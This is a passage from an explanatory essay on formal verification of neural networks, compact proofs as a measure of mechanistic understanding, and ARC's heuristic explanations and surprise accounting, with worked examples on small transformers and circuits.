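| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after small changes to the image | 123 of 200 |

Verification has become much faster since researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties. Some of those early checks took days, and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every problem with a time limit of just under two minutes.

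Some of the competition's properties are small consistency requirements. One group of problems includes networks that estimate how many records in a database match a query. If such a network estimates that 500 customers are over 30 and 600 are over 40, its answers contradict each other, since everyone over 40 is also over 30. The specifications rule this out by requiring larger estimates for broader queries, though a network that doubled every true count would also meet this requirement. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the group, which also covers other kinds of network. A database designer who has such a proof can rely on the estimates to be consistent, but still doesn't know how the network produces them.

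Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are much harder to verify. Their attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Such products are hard to bound with linear formulas. For example, if q and k lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most the smaller of the two. But that bound isn't linear, and verifiers need a lot of computation to carry it through later layers.

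In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) rewrite this limit as q − ReLU(q − k), which is closely related to the maximum network, so that they can use existing methods for ReLU. On six-layer transformers, their method certified changes to a word up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. The networks only classify text as positive or negative, and each test varied a single word. Liu and colleagues say that transformer verification "still remains at a very early stage".

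Another tool in the competition, ACT, reported proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers. This result is hard to assess because the benchmark's designers had removed the cases for which they could find counterexamples, so an incorrect report of a proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested its method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. For one size of change to the input, the method certified in 40% of samples that the model's next word would stay the same. However, these certificates are evidence rather than proof, because the method multiplies its estimate of the possible error by a safety factor of 2, chosen after a factor of 1.5 had produced false certificates in tests. GPT-2 is also small by current standards. Llama-3.1-8B has about 65 times as many parameters, and about 100,000 times as many as the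 competition's vision transformers.

Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do much of the work of formal proof, and this has gone well. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build the competition's runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, and the organisers marked none of its answers wrong. AI can also produce very long checkable proofs, as the Riemann hypothesis shows.

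The programme's demand for proofs that outsiders can check is further from being met. The competition does not yet require a tool to supply a proof when it reports that a property holds, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. Users therefore have to trust the verifier, a complicated program that may have bugs. The organisers marked 94 of the fourth-placed tool's answers, and one of the winner's, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also model the network's arithmetic as exact, while a real network rounds its results, so their theorems are about a slightly idealised network.

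### What the guarantee leaves out

The main objection to the programme, made in Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique among other places, is that a guarantee covers only the written specification and the world model. This applies even to small examples. In one competition benchmark, the task is to prove that a network can keep a drone stable. The winner solved all 80 problems, but the specification models the drone with a small neural network trained to approximate how a real drone moves. If the approximation is poor, the real drone may crash even though the theorem is true.

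The specification can also leave out what people care about. Bollig notes that to prove an animal classifier correct, we would have to write down exactly when a picture shows a dog. If we could do that, we "probably would not need a neural network anymore". Researchers therefore prove something easier, usually that small changes to a picture won't change its label. Such a proof does not show that the label is right, and the competition's vision transformers label only about 60% of test images correctly.

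This is even harder for language. One benchmark tests networks that recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, or is asking for medical advice. Its designers rephrased each sentence in several ways, converted the results into lists of numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier checks every point in the box, but a new way of asking the same question may fall outside it, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the separate model that converts sentences into numbers.

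Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and offer several replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If a proof covers n steps and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the system meets the specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is a sensible way to state a guarantee, but the result depends heavily on ε. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million guarantees at least 99.9%, while one in a thousand guarantees only about 37%. People have to estimate ε from evidence about the world because the proof can't establish it.

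Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can become dangerous by carrying out complicated plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible. This does not seem to follow, because a system can do harm with one plan that works, while the guarantee needs a model that is accurate for every plan the system might try. A model inside a powerful AI system may also be no easier to understand than the rest of it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build an accurate and interpretable model of human behaviour. They suggest allowing for a set of possible human behaviours and proving that the system is safe under all of them. That would be sound, but the wider the set, the harder it is to prove anything useful, just as the range calculation gave a limit of 2 when the true limit was 1.

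A better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outside experts can dispute them. The programme looks strongest where the specification is simple. Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. People can state these properties precisely without defining "harm".

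So the programme does need human understanding, but mostly of the specification and the world model. If the world differs from the model, the theorem no longer applies. Someone who understood the network could still try to predict what it would do, but a user who has only the guarantee would have little basis for predicting it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong and handing control to a trustworthy backup when they appear. This could work for a self-driving car that can slow down and pull over. The backup is less clear for an AI system that gives advice, since people may act on a harmful answer before anyone notices that the model was wrong.

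## The view that a short proof measures understanding

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's internal computation to describe the algorithm it carries out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross, who works in this field and on software verification, and seven co-authors argue that people understand a network to the extent that they can write a short proof of how well it performs. A reader can learn how a small network works from a proof with two cases, but not from one with a million branches.

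Two kinds of proof require no understanding of the network. Anyone can run the network on every possible input and count the right answers. The record of that computation proves the network's exact accuracy but explains nothing. Anyone can also prove, without looking at the network, that its accuracy is at least 0%. This is a vacuous bound, meaning one too loose to be useful.

A proof that checks only some of the inputs can be just as unhelpful as one that checks them all. If a network is always right, running it on half of the inputs proves that its accuracy is at least 50%. In the podcast interview *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross told Filan that such proofs are the baseline. Someone who proves more with the same amount of computation must have found something that many inputs have in common. The result is a compact proof, which is much shorter than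 running the network on every input.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested this idea on small transformers that output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K was 4 and each number was between 0 and 63, giving 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on fewer than 2.5% of the inputs. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. They were small enough to run on every input, so the researchers could compare what they had proved with how the networks actually behaved.

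They first worked out how the networks do the task. Each network has one attention layer, which gives every number in the input a weight and blends their contributions in proportion. A number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller. If the input is 12, 31, 60, 58, then 60 gets about 92% of the weight and 58 gets nearly all the rest. Each number mostly raises its own score as the answer, so the network in effect copies the number with the most weight. Copying is unreliable for roughly the seven smallest numbers, but this hardly affects accuracy because only 2,401 inputs consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6.

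Each proof consists of a program that computes a percentage from a network's parameters and a mathematical argument that this percentage is never higher than the network's accuracy, whatever the parameters are. Because the argument is short compared with the list of parameters, the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They compared 102 proof strategies: running the network on every input, one "cubic" strategy and 100 "sub-cubic" ones.

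The cubic strategy is named for the computation it needs, which grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64. It uses the way the attention layer blends contributions. For the input 12, 31, 60, 5, each wrong answer has a total, with one term for each number in the input, that is positive when 60 outscores that answer. Leaving aside the small effect of order, this total is exactly halfway between the totals for 12, 12, 60, 5 and 31, 31, 60, 5. If the network gets both of those inputs right, it must get the original right too.

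The program therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The last number matters because the network produces its answer at that position. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, such combinations, and for each one the program assumes the least favourable order. It proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3% with about 34 million operations, enough to run the network on about four inputs by the paper's estimates. The bound is below the true accuracy partly because the program has to count an input as wrong if the network fails on a simpler input it relies on.

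The sub-cubic strategies can't go through every combination of three numbers, so they use more of what the researchers knew about the mechanism. Numbers well below the largest get very little weight, so the program groups them and assumes the worst possible values for them. If a smaller number is too close to the largest, the program counts the input as wrong without analysing it further.

Some of these strategies also simplify the attention scores, which determine the weights. The scores form a 64 × 64 table, with one entry for each pairing of the last number with a number that might receive weight. The last number barely affects the scores, so a single list of 64 scores reproduces the table almost exactly. In this list, larger numbers have higher scores. Other strategies simplify the direct route, by which the last number affects the answer without passing through the attention layer. This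 route contributes very little to the answer.

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without an averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified scores and direct route | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
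| The same, with the cheapest checks on what the simplifications leave out | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

Some parts of the network offset each other. A program that finds the lowest value of each part separately misses this, just as carrying ranges through a network can treat one input as both 0 and 1. The averaging step moves the average contribution of one part into the other before the program looks for the lowest values, so most of the offsetting is already counted. Without this step, the proved accuracy falls by half.

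The advantage over running every input grows quickly with K. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer inputs. For K = 20, running every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. With the cubic strategy, they proved an accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

To measure how much understanding a proof uses, the researchers counted the quantities it leaves unexplained, which the program has to compute one by one. Running every input leaves about a billion, the cubic strategy about 16,000, and the sub-cubic strategies between 4,000 and 8,000. Proofs that left fewer quantities unexplained tended to be shorter. This is weak evidence for the thesis, because computing more quantities one by one naturally takes longer.

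A comparison between networks is more convincing. A single list of scores fits some of the 151 networks better than others. For a given strategy, the networks that the list fits better tend to have higher proved accuracies, and for one group of strategies the fit accounts for about 41% of the variation. So a more faithful explanation tends to give a better proof of the same length.

### Why shorter proofs prove less

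The simplified scores differ slightly from the real ones. These differences look like random noise and have little effect on the network, but a proof has to rule out the possibility that they add up in the worst way. Suppose there are 100 leftover terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, the total will usually be around 0.1 in size. A proof that uses only the size of each term must allow for a total of 1.

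The problem is worse when a network multiplies tables of numbers together. One of Gross and colleagues' networks computes its attention scores by multiplying four tables. They removed the main patterns from each table and multiplied out what was left. These leftovers change the difference between two scores by less than 1.85. Raising a number by one changes its score by about 7, so the leftovers are too small to change which number gets the most weight.

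But multiplying out the tables takes too many steps for the shortest proofs. A quicker check finds the most that each table can magnify its input and multiplies these four factors together. This gives a limit of 43, so the check can't rule out that the network confuses numbers that are six apart. An even quicker check, which looks only at the overall size of the entries in each table, gives a limit of 2,732, about six times the difference between the scores for 0 and 63. The researchers found better methods than these, but when they used a check of this kind on the direct route, the proved accuracy still fell to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

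Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason people could follow for why such errors don't build up. Gross compared this to biology in a conversation with Filan. We can explain how a person grows by describing the processes of growth, but to prove that the person will grow, we would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, and some poisons are lethal in tiny doses.

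This suggests that proof demands more than understanding does. Someone who asks how the network finds the largest number wants to know about the weights and the copying, and usually doesn't need a demonstration that nothing else interferes. Researchers who accept explanations short of proof don't require that demonstration, and some of them have studied the same kind of network.

### Clock arithmetic and shuffles

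The networks that find the largest number have no ReLU units, which are much harder to summarise than attention. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that does have them. The network adds numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours, so 58 + 3 gives 2.

Earlier researchers had described the algorithm. The network represents each number as a point on a circle and averages the points for the two inputs. If s is the angle that represents the sum, the average lies along the line at angle s/2, so the network has to double this angle to get the answer. But the researchers' only confirmation that the ReLU layer does the doubling came from running it on every input.

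Yip and colleagues worked out how the layer does it. Each unit has its own angle φ, which determines how strongly it responds to s/2. The unit then adds to the score of every possible answer, in a pattern shifted by 2φ, twice its own angle. The units are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so adding up their contributions is much like finding the area under a curve by dividing it into narrow rectangles, one for each unit. If t is the angle that stands for a possible answer, the exact area over a full turn of φ is:

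∫ ReLU(cos(s/2 + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(s − t)

The right-hand side is largest when t equals s, which is when the answer is correct. A change of variable shows why this holds for every input. If θ = s/2 + φ, the second factor becomes cos(2θ − (s − t)), and s appears nowhere else. The total over a full turn is the same wherever we start, so the area is cos(s − t) times a constant independent of the input. We only need to check that the constant is positive. This argument replaces 3,481 checks, one for each pair of inputs, and it still works if the clock has a different number of hours.

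The real layer has a limited number of rectangles, so the researchers also had to bound the error. They computed a non-vacuous bound in time proportional to the number of parameters. Gross nevertheless described the bounds to Filan as "kind of bad". Some rectangles are too tall and others too short, and these errors largely cancel, but nobody had explained why they cancel so well. Gross added that getting stuck while shortening a proof had repeatedly revealed something about the network that Gross had not understood. This is some of the best support for the thesis, because researchers can use an unexpectedly long proof to find a gap in their explanation.

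In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of how a network works. Their main networks take two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and work out which rearrangement results from doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) says that such networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) reproduced the set-up but explained the networks in terms of cosets, equal-sized blocks into which a set of rearrangements can be divided.

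Wu and colleagues tried to turn each explanation into a program that computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The program checks the explanation against the network's parameters, so a false explanation gives a low but valid bound. They could not get a useful bound from either earlier explanation.

They then found a structure that both had missed. The networks learn a small set of directions, and each shuffle permutes them. For shuffles of five objects, one such set consists of five evenly spaced directions in four-dimensional space. If a network followed this scheme exactly, its score for any answer would depend only on the shuffle that turns the right answer into that one. The 1.7 million scores, one for each combination of two inputs and a possible answer, would then take at most 120 different values. The resulting program is three times as fast as running the network on every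 input, and it proves an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks.

Both earlier explanations had evidence behind them, so a test that can tell them apart from a fuller one is useful. But the test is not neutral, because the people who failed to get a proof from the earlier explanations had an explanation of their own, and someone more determined might have succeeded. Even with the new explanation, more than half of the networks lack a 95% guarantee.

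### From small networks to language models

People had to write the proof for each of these tasks by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to avoid this for language models. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train to describe the activity in all of a model's layers at once, as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept that people recognise.

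The proof scheme first assumes the crosscoder's description is correct and computes how well the model would then perform. It then bounds how far the real model can depart from the description, one layer at a time. These bounds can grow quickly. If each of ten layers can at most double an error, an error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10 by the end.

Error also arises because a crosscoder lists features without describing how they combine. Suppose one feature adds 1 to the input of a ReLU unit and another subtracts 1. Separately they produce outputs of 1 and 0, which sum to 1, but together they produce 0. Checking every combination of features would take far too long. The scheme therefore uses only the strongest feature at each unit and counts the others as error.

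The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes short stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total size of the features' contributions at a typical unit. Penalising the other contributions during training raised this share to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each unit of one layer, a crosscoder trained with this penalty retained 63% of the performance that its full description recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

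Even so, the scheme gives a useful bound within a single layer of units but not for a whole model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* mainly uses the error terms to identify features that interact. This use of the thesis doesn't depend on finishing a proof, though it provides no guarantee about the model.

Gross had expected something like this. He told Filan that for large models as companies deploy them, the only realistic proofs would consist of running the model on its inputs and merging a few inputs that are nearly identical, such as two capitalisations of the same word. Developers might get further by retraining a model to fit a partial explanation of it, which could be worth doing where the stakes are very high. For most purposes, Gross would rather have an AI system write an ordinary program and then prove things about that program.

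### Whether length is the right measure

Gross wanted a measure that people couldn't satisfy with an empty explanation. An existing test, causal scrubbing, replaces the activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant with activity from other inputs, and checks whether the network still performs well. Gross pointed out to Filan that the explanation "the whole network" passes this test perfectly, since it treats nothing as irrelevant. Rewarding short descriptions doesn't solve the problem. "It outputs the largest number" is short and may be accurate, but it leaves out how the network finds that number. A good compact proof is harder to fake, because it has to be short and connect the parameters to the result.

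In the original experiment, however, Gross and colleagues first interpreted the networks by the usual methods, then used what they had learned to write the proofs. They acknowledge that the proofs "did not lead to qualitatively novel insights". The experiment therefore shows that people who understand a network can write shorter proofs about it, but it is much weaker evidence that reading a short proof will lead people to understand the network. The work on clock arithmetic is better evidence for that, because the search for a shorter proof led the researchers to study a layer that others had treated as a black box.

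Proof length doesn't match insight very closely either. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than running the network on every input, yet Gross says it needs only one idea, that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number. The proof doesn't depend on this number being the largest. Most people would say the main part of the explanation is that larger numbers get more weight. That fact matters for the sub-cubic proofs, which are only about 16 times shorter than the cubic proof and prove much less. Simplifying the attention scores saved no operations at this size and would save some only with a larger range of numbers.

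Much of a proof's length has nothing to do with the explanation. When Filan asked how much of these proofs goes on "annoying error terms", Gross answered "essentially all of it". The idealised account of the network takes very little computation, and nearly all the work is showing that the real network is close to it. Gross compared this work to the statistical tests in a scientific study, which are tedious but much the same from one study to the next. This is a fair defence, since the methods for the largest-number task did carry over to clock arithmetic and shuffles. But it also means that someone who wants to understand the network should read the general argument, which proof length doesn't measure, and skip most of the work on error terms.

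Ordinary mathematics also has short proofs that explain less than longer ones. For example, multiplying out the brackets proves that the product of two sums of two squares is itself a sum of two squares. A proof using a square root of −1 takes longer but, unlike the shorter one, extends to other cases. It saves work only when we count the work of proving the whole family of results. Proof length may therefore be a better guide to understanding when one argument has to cover many theorems or many networks.

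The length of a proof also depends on the proof system. A system that had the network's accuracy as an axiom would allow a one-line proof. Gross and colleagues largely avoid this problem by counting the operations needed to check a proof and by accepting standard systems in which checking time is proportional to length.

The choice of theorem is a more serious difficulty, especially for consistency. Suppose a network estimates how many customers are over a certain age by adding up one non-negative amount for each year of age above it. Its estimate for "over 30" can't be lower than its estimate for "over 40", because it includes all the same amounts and ten more. This compact proof of consistency explains why the two answers never conflict, but it doesn't show where the amounts come from or whether they are right. Readers of a compact proof can expect to understand only the features of the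 network that the theorem depends on.

Gross thinks that the choice of theorem matters less when the proof is very short. The theorem might be only that a second AI model always judges the output safe. That isn't a reliable definition of safety, but a short enough proof would show people what makes the output look safe, and they could then see whether it is. Gross also gave Filan an example of how much a modest theorem can rule out. If engineers prove that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print", they have also proved that attackers can't run whatever code they like on it, because such code could print. This works because nearly any serious security failure would break the modest property too. Consistency is less useful in this way, since a network can be badly wrong about the world without contradicting itself.

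Filan also suggested that an AI system might produce a compact proof that doesn't help its readers understand the network. This is possible because the measure includes the time needed to check a proof but not the time needed to find it. A proof may include a long list of numbers found by an enormous search, with no explanation of why they work. Gross replied that such a proof would at least establish that a short explanation exists. There would still be a "translation problem" between the language of mathematics and the language of the brain, but Gross was optimistic that people could solve it if the proof was compact enough.

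The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives some idea of how hard translation can be. Checking the hypothesis one case at a time would never end, so any finite proof is infinitely shorter than brute force, yet people couldn't follow the Lean proof. Gross could fairly answer that a proof of 17 million lines is not compact. But on that answer, the standard is whether a person can take in the proof, and a proof can be millions of times shorter than running the network on every input and still be far too long for a person to take in.

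## The view that an explanation need not be a proof

A proof about a network must allow for every way the network's parts might interact, including accidental interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour being explained. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that this makes proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC is a non-profit that looks for ways to verify that a powerful AI system will behave safely in unforeseen situations. It supported the research on compact proofs, but it wants explanations that don't require proof.

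Suppose one unit in an image network detects curves and passes its signal to a later unit that also detects curves. Most researchers would say that the later unit gets its information from the earlier one. To prove it, they would have to show that no other unit cancels the signal. ARC thinks it is reasonable to assume that no unit does so until someone finds one that does.

### Why a tenth of π's digits should be zeros

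Mathematicians expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros in the long run, because nothing known about π favours one digit over another. A proof would have to exclude every pattern that might favour one. ARC cites this as a case where mathematicians consider a proof out of reach.

In 1853 William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, published π to 607 decimal places after nearly two and a half years of calculation by hand. Samora (2026), in *The Afterlife of Pi*, counts 58 zeros among them, close to the expected 61, but only 44 sevens. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan noticed the shortage, which might have been a property of π or just chance. If the digits were random, a particular digit would turn up 44 times or fewer in about 1.2% of sequences of this length. But any of the ten digits could have been the rare one, so about one random sequence in nine would have a shortage this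 large. That is weak evidence of a pattern. (Shanks had also made a mistake, and the digits after the 527th place are wrong.)

Reasoning of this kind can give quite detailed predictions. The Collatz conjecture, another of ARC's examples, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Tripling an odd number and adding one gives an even number, so at least one halving follows. If we treat each further halving as depending on a coin toss, there will be two halvings on average. Together, that step and the two halvings multiply the number by about 3/4, so a starting number n should reach 1 after about 10.4 × ln n steps, where ln is the natural logarithm, or about 144 steps for a million.

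In 2026 Lech Mazur proved that at least some fixed fraction of starting numbers reach 1 within 10.46 × ln n steps. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematics, hosts the computer-checked proof and lists the full conjecture as open. The coin-toss argument gives nearly the same figure for typical numbers in a few lines, but it doesn't prove anything about any of them.

### Estimates in place of bounds

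A heuristic explanation, in ARC's sense, is an argument that assumes the parts of a system are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation between them. ARC's researchers call this default the presumption of independence.

A heuristic explanation gives a best guess instead of the bound that a proof gives. If 100 leftover terms are each 0.01 or −0.01, a proof has to allow for a total of 1, but a heuristic explanation estimates the total as 0. If someone later finds that the terms all have the same sign on certain inputs, the estimate must change, though the proved bound would still be correct.

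Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of one of the networks that output the largest of several numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors that the proof bounds. ARC reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

### Surprise accounting

An explanation that need not be a proof can easily explain nothing, so ARC measures how surprising the facts remain once we have the explanation. It measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit and ten heads in a row have ten.

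Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The explanation adds surprise of its own whenever it relies on a fact that could easily have been otherwise. This added surprise corresponds to the length of a proof, and the surprise that remains after the explanation corresponds to the looseness of a bound. Both are measured in bits, so we can add them.

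ARC illustrates this with a circuit that has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate swaps TRUE and FALSE. The top half of the circuit uses seven AND and OR gates to combine the eight inputs in pairs until one value is left. The bottom half does the same, and a final OR gate combines the two results. Some of the connections have NOT gates. The gates look randomly arranged, but the circuit seems to output TRUE whatever the inputs are.

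1. *No explanation.* There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. If each output were a coin toss, 256 TRUEs would be worth 256 bits.
2. *The final gate is an OR.* It could have been an AND, so noticing this costs 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE is now worth only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 256 × 0.415, or about 107.25 bits.
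3. *The NOT gates follow a pattern.* Each connection in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. Where the eight inputs enter, exactly one partner in each pair has a NOT gate. In the seven later pairs, both have one or neither does. These 15 facts cost 15 bits. They imply that partners tend to have opposite values. The tendency halves with each layer, because we still assume that the AND and OR gates are random, but enough remains to raise the chance of a final TRUE from 75% to about 78%. The total is 16 + 91.17, or about 107.17 bits.
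4. *The AND and OR gates follow a pattern too.* Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the other way round. These seven facts cost 7 bits. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", a law named after the same De Morgan, so the bottom half is exactly the negation of the top half. A statement or its negation is always TRUE, so no surprise remains. The total is 23 bits.

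The third step hardly lowers the total, but the fourth would not work without it. The example also shows how new structure overturns a heuristic explanation. The best guesses for how often the circuit outputs TRUE, first 75% and then 78%, were both wrong.

The last explanation can't be overturned, because it is also a proof. Anyone who checks its 23 facts knows what the circuit does on all 256 inputs, and can predict that replacing the final OR with an AND would make the circuit output FALSE every time. So an explanation can satisfy both standards where the structure is exact, but the standards differ where there is no structure to find. If the circuit scrambled its inputs like a cryptographic hash function, for example, ARC would expect no explanation to do better than treating the output as random.

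ARC knows that there is almost certainly nothing more to find in this circuit, because its researchers built it by choosing the top half at random, copying its negation and joining the two halves. For a trained network, they would compare the total surprise with how much selection went into finding the parameters. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. On this test, a memorised table of answers can count as a full explanation, but only if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

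### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's plan requires surprising regularities in a network to have explanations of this kind. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a similar belief about mathematics the "no coincidence principle". Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives the example in *Returning to ARC* (2026) of simulated billiard balls that gather on one side of a table for no obvious reason. He says people have eventually worked out why in essentially every such case. He thinks neural networks very likely have explanations too, because they are not different in kind from other computations, though they are far more complicated.

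An explanation may exist but be too hard to find, so ARC's plan also depends on finding the explanation being not much harder than finding the behaviour. Training finds the behaviour by adjusting the parameters in many small steps, and ARC hopes that a similar search, run alongside training, could find the explanation. Christiano gives this less than an even chance, and gives about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

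The history of mathematics supports the first of these hopes better than the second. Mathematicians choose which regularities to work on and tend to prefer ones they have some prospect of explaining, whereas training a network does not select for regularities that can be explained.

### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a goal that made its progress easier to judge. *Competing with sampling* proposes to estimate a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Random sampling means running the network on randomly chosen inputs and averaging the results. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every network has an explanation that makes this possible and is not much longer than the network's list of parameters.

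Sampling works badly for rare events. Suppose a system causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in all.

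ARC doesn't allow its estimates to generalise from examples. Suppose a crude explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Most people would conclude that it usually outputs 1. Under ARC's method, the estimate would use 1 for those 100 inputs but stay at an average of 0 for the rest, since the explanation gives no reason why the inputs should resemble one another. This rule forces the explanation to supply that reason, though it seems perverse to learn so little from the examples.

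The explanation could also succeed trivially by including the answer. To prevent this, ARC requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. This requirement is close to Avigad's idea that people who understand a proof can do more with it than repeat it.

But ARC doesn't expect people to read these explanations, which may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. A program would use them to compute the estimates. In a reply to readers, Christiano says that an explanation of a chess-playing network should let us predict how often the network wins from a given position. If the network stopped trying to win in certain situations, the predicted chance of winning would fall. But the output would never include the word "trying", and nobody could use the explanation to teach a person the rules of chess. The software would then have some of the abilities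 that make up understanding, but people would have only its estimates.

### From random networks to trained ones

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) beat sampling on untrained networks, whose parameters are random, without running the networks.

Their method starts with inputs that follow a bell curve centred on 0. If a unit adds two such inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, the sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √2. An exact formula gives the average after ReLU, which here is √2/√(2π), or about 0.56. Each unit in the next layer adds up hundreds of such outputs, so its sum follows a bell curve closely but not exactly. The method therefore tracks each unit's average, how pairs of units vary together, and corrections that involve three or four units at a time. It carries these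 figures forward layer by layer to the output.

In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to speed up the programs.

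The results for rare events matter more to ARC. When there is only enough computation for about 5,700 samples, sampling gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in 5,700. Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than that with a typical error below 30%.

All this depends on the parameters being random. Training can create relationships among many units at once, and the method would discard these as negligible. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, from each stage of training to the next, to be much harder.

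Even very small trained networks are hard to explain, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found with *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One of them has ten parameters and picks out the smaller of two numbers, erring about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's explanation of it has a total surprise of about 40 bits. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the parameters accounts for 14 of these, and comparing pairs of coefficients accounts for another 4. The other 22 come from two pairs of coefficients that are equal to within about one part in 2,000. Training probably had to select for those near-equalities, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

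ARC more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432, and Llama-3.1-8B has nearly 20 million times as many as that. The 432-parameter network finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers found that some of its units keep track of the largest number so far, or of the largest when one number is left out. They used this idea to design by hand a larger network that is right 99% of the time. That would be a considerable success by the usual standards of interpretability research, but by their own standard the explanation is incomplete, because they could not use it to estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as sampling does.

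According to jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*, ARC is offering more than $150,000 in prizes for methods that predict a network's average output without relying on sampling.

### Facts learned from data

Critics also object that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the text it learned from did, and an explanation of the model has to include this as an unexplained fact. But if any fact can be included this way, an explanation could include "the model behaves well when asked to", which is what safety researchers want explained. A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 thought the programme was most likely to fail on this point.

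A search for explanations can also go beyond what a model has learned. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the law of gravity that connects the two. A search that rewards elegant explanations might use up its computation deriving that law, even though it plays no part in how the model works.

ARC once considered treating some facts about computation as brute regularities, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano now holds that everything in a pure computation has an explanation, and that only facts about the data may go unexplained. ARC would prefer the simplest of these facts. "Obama follows Barack" is very simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts would not select it.

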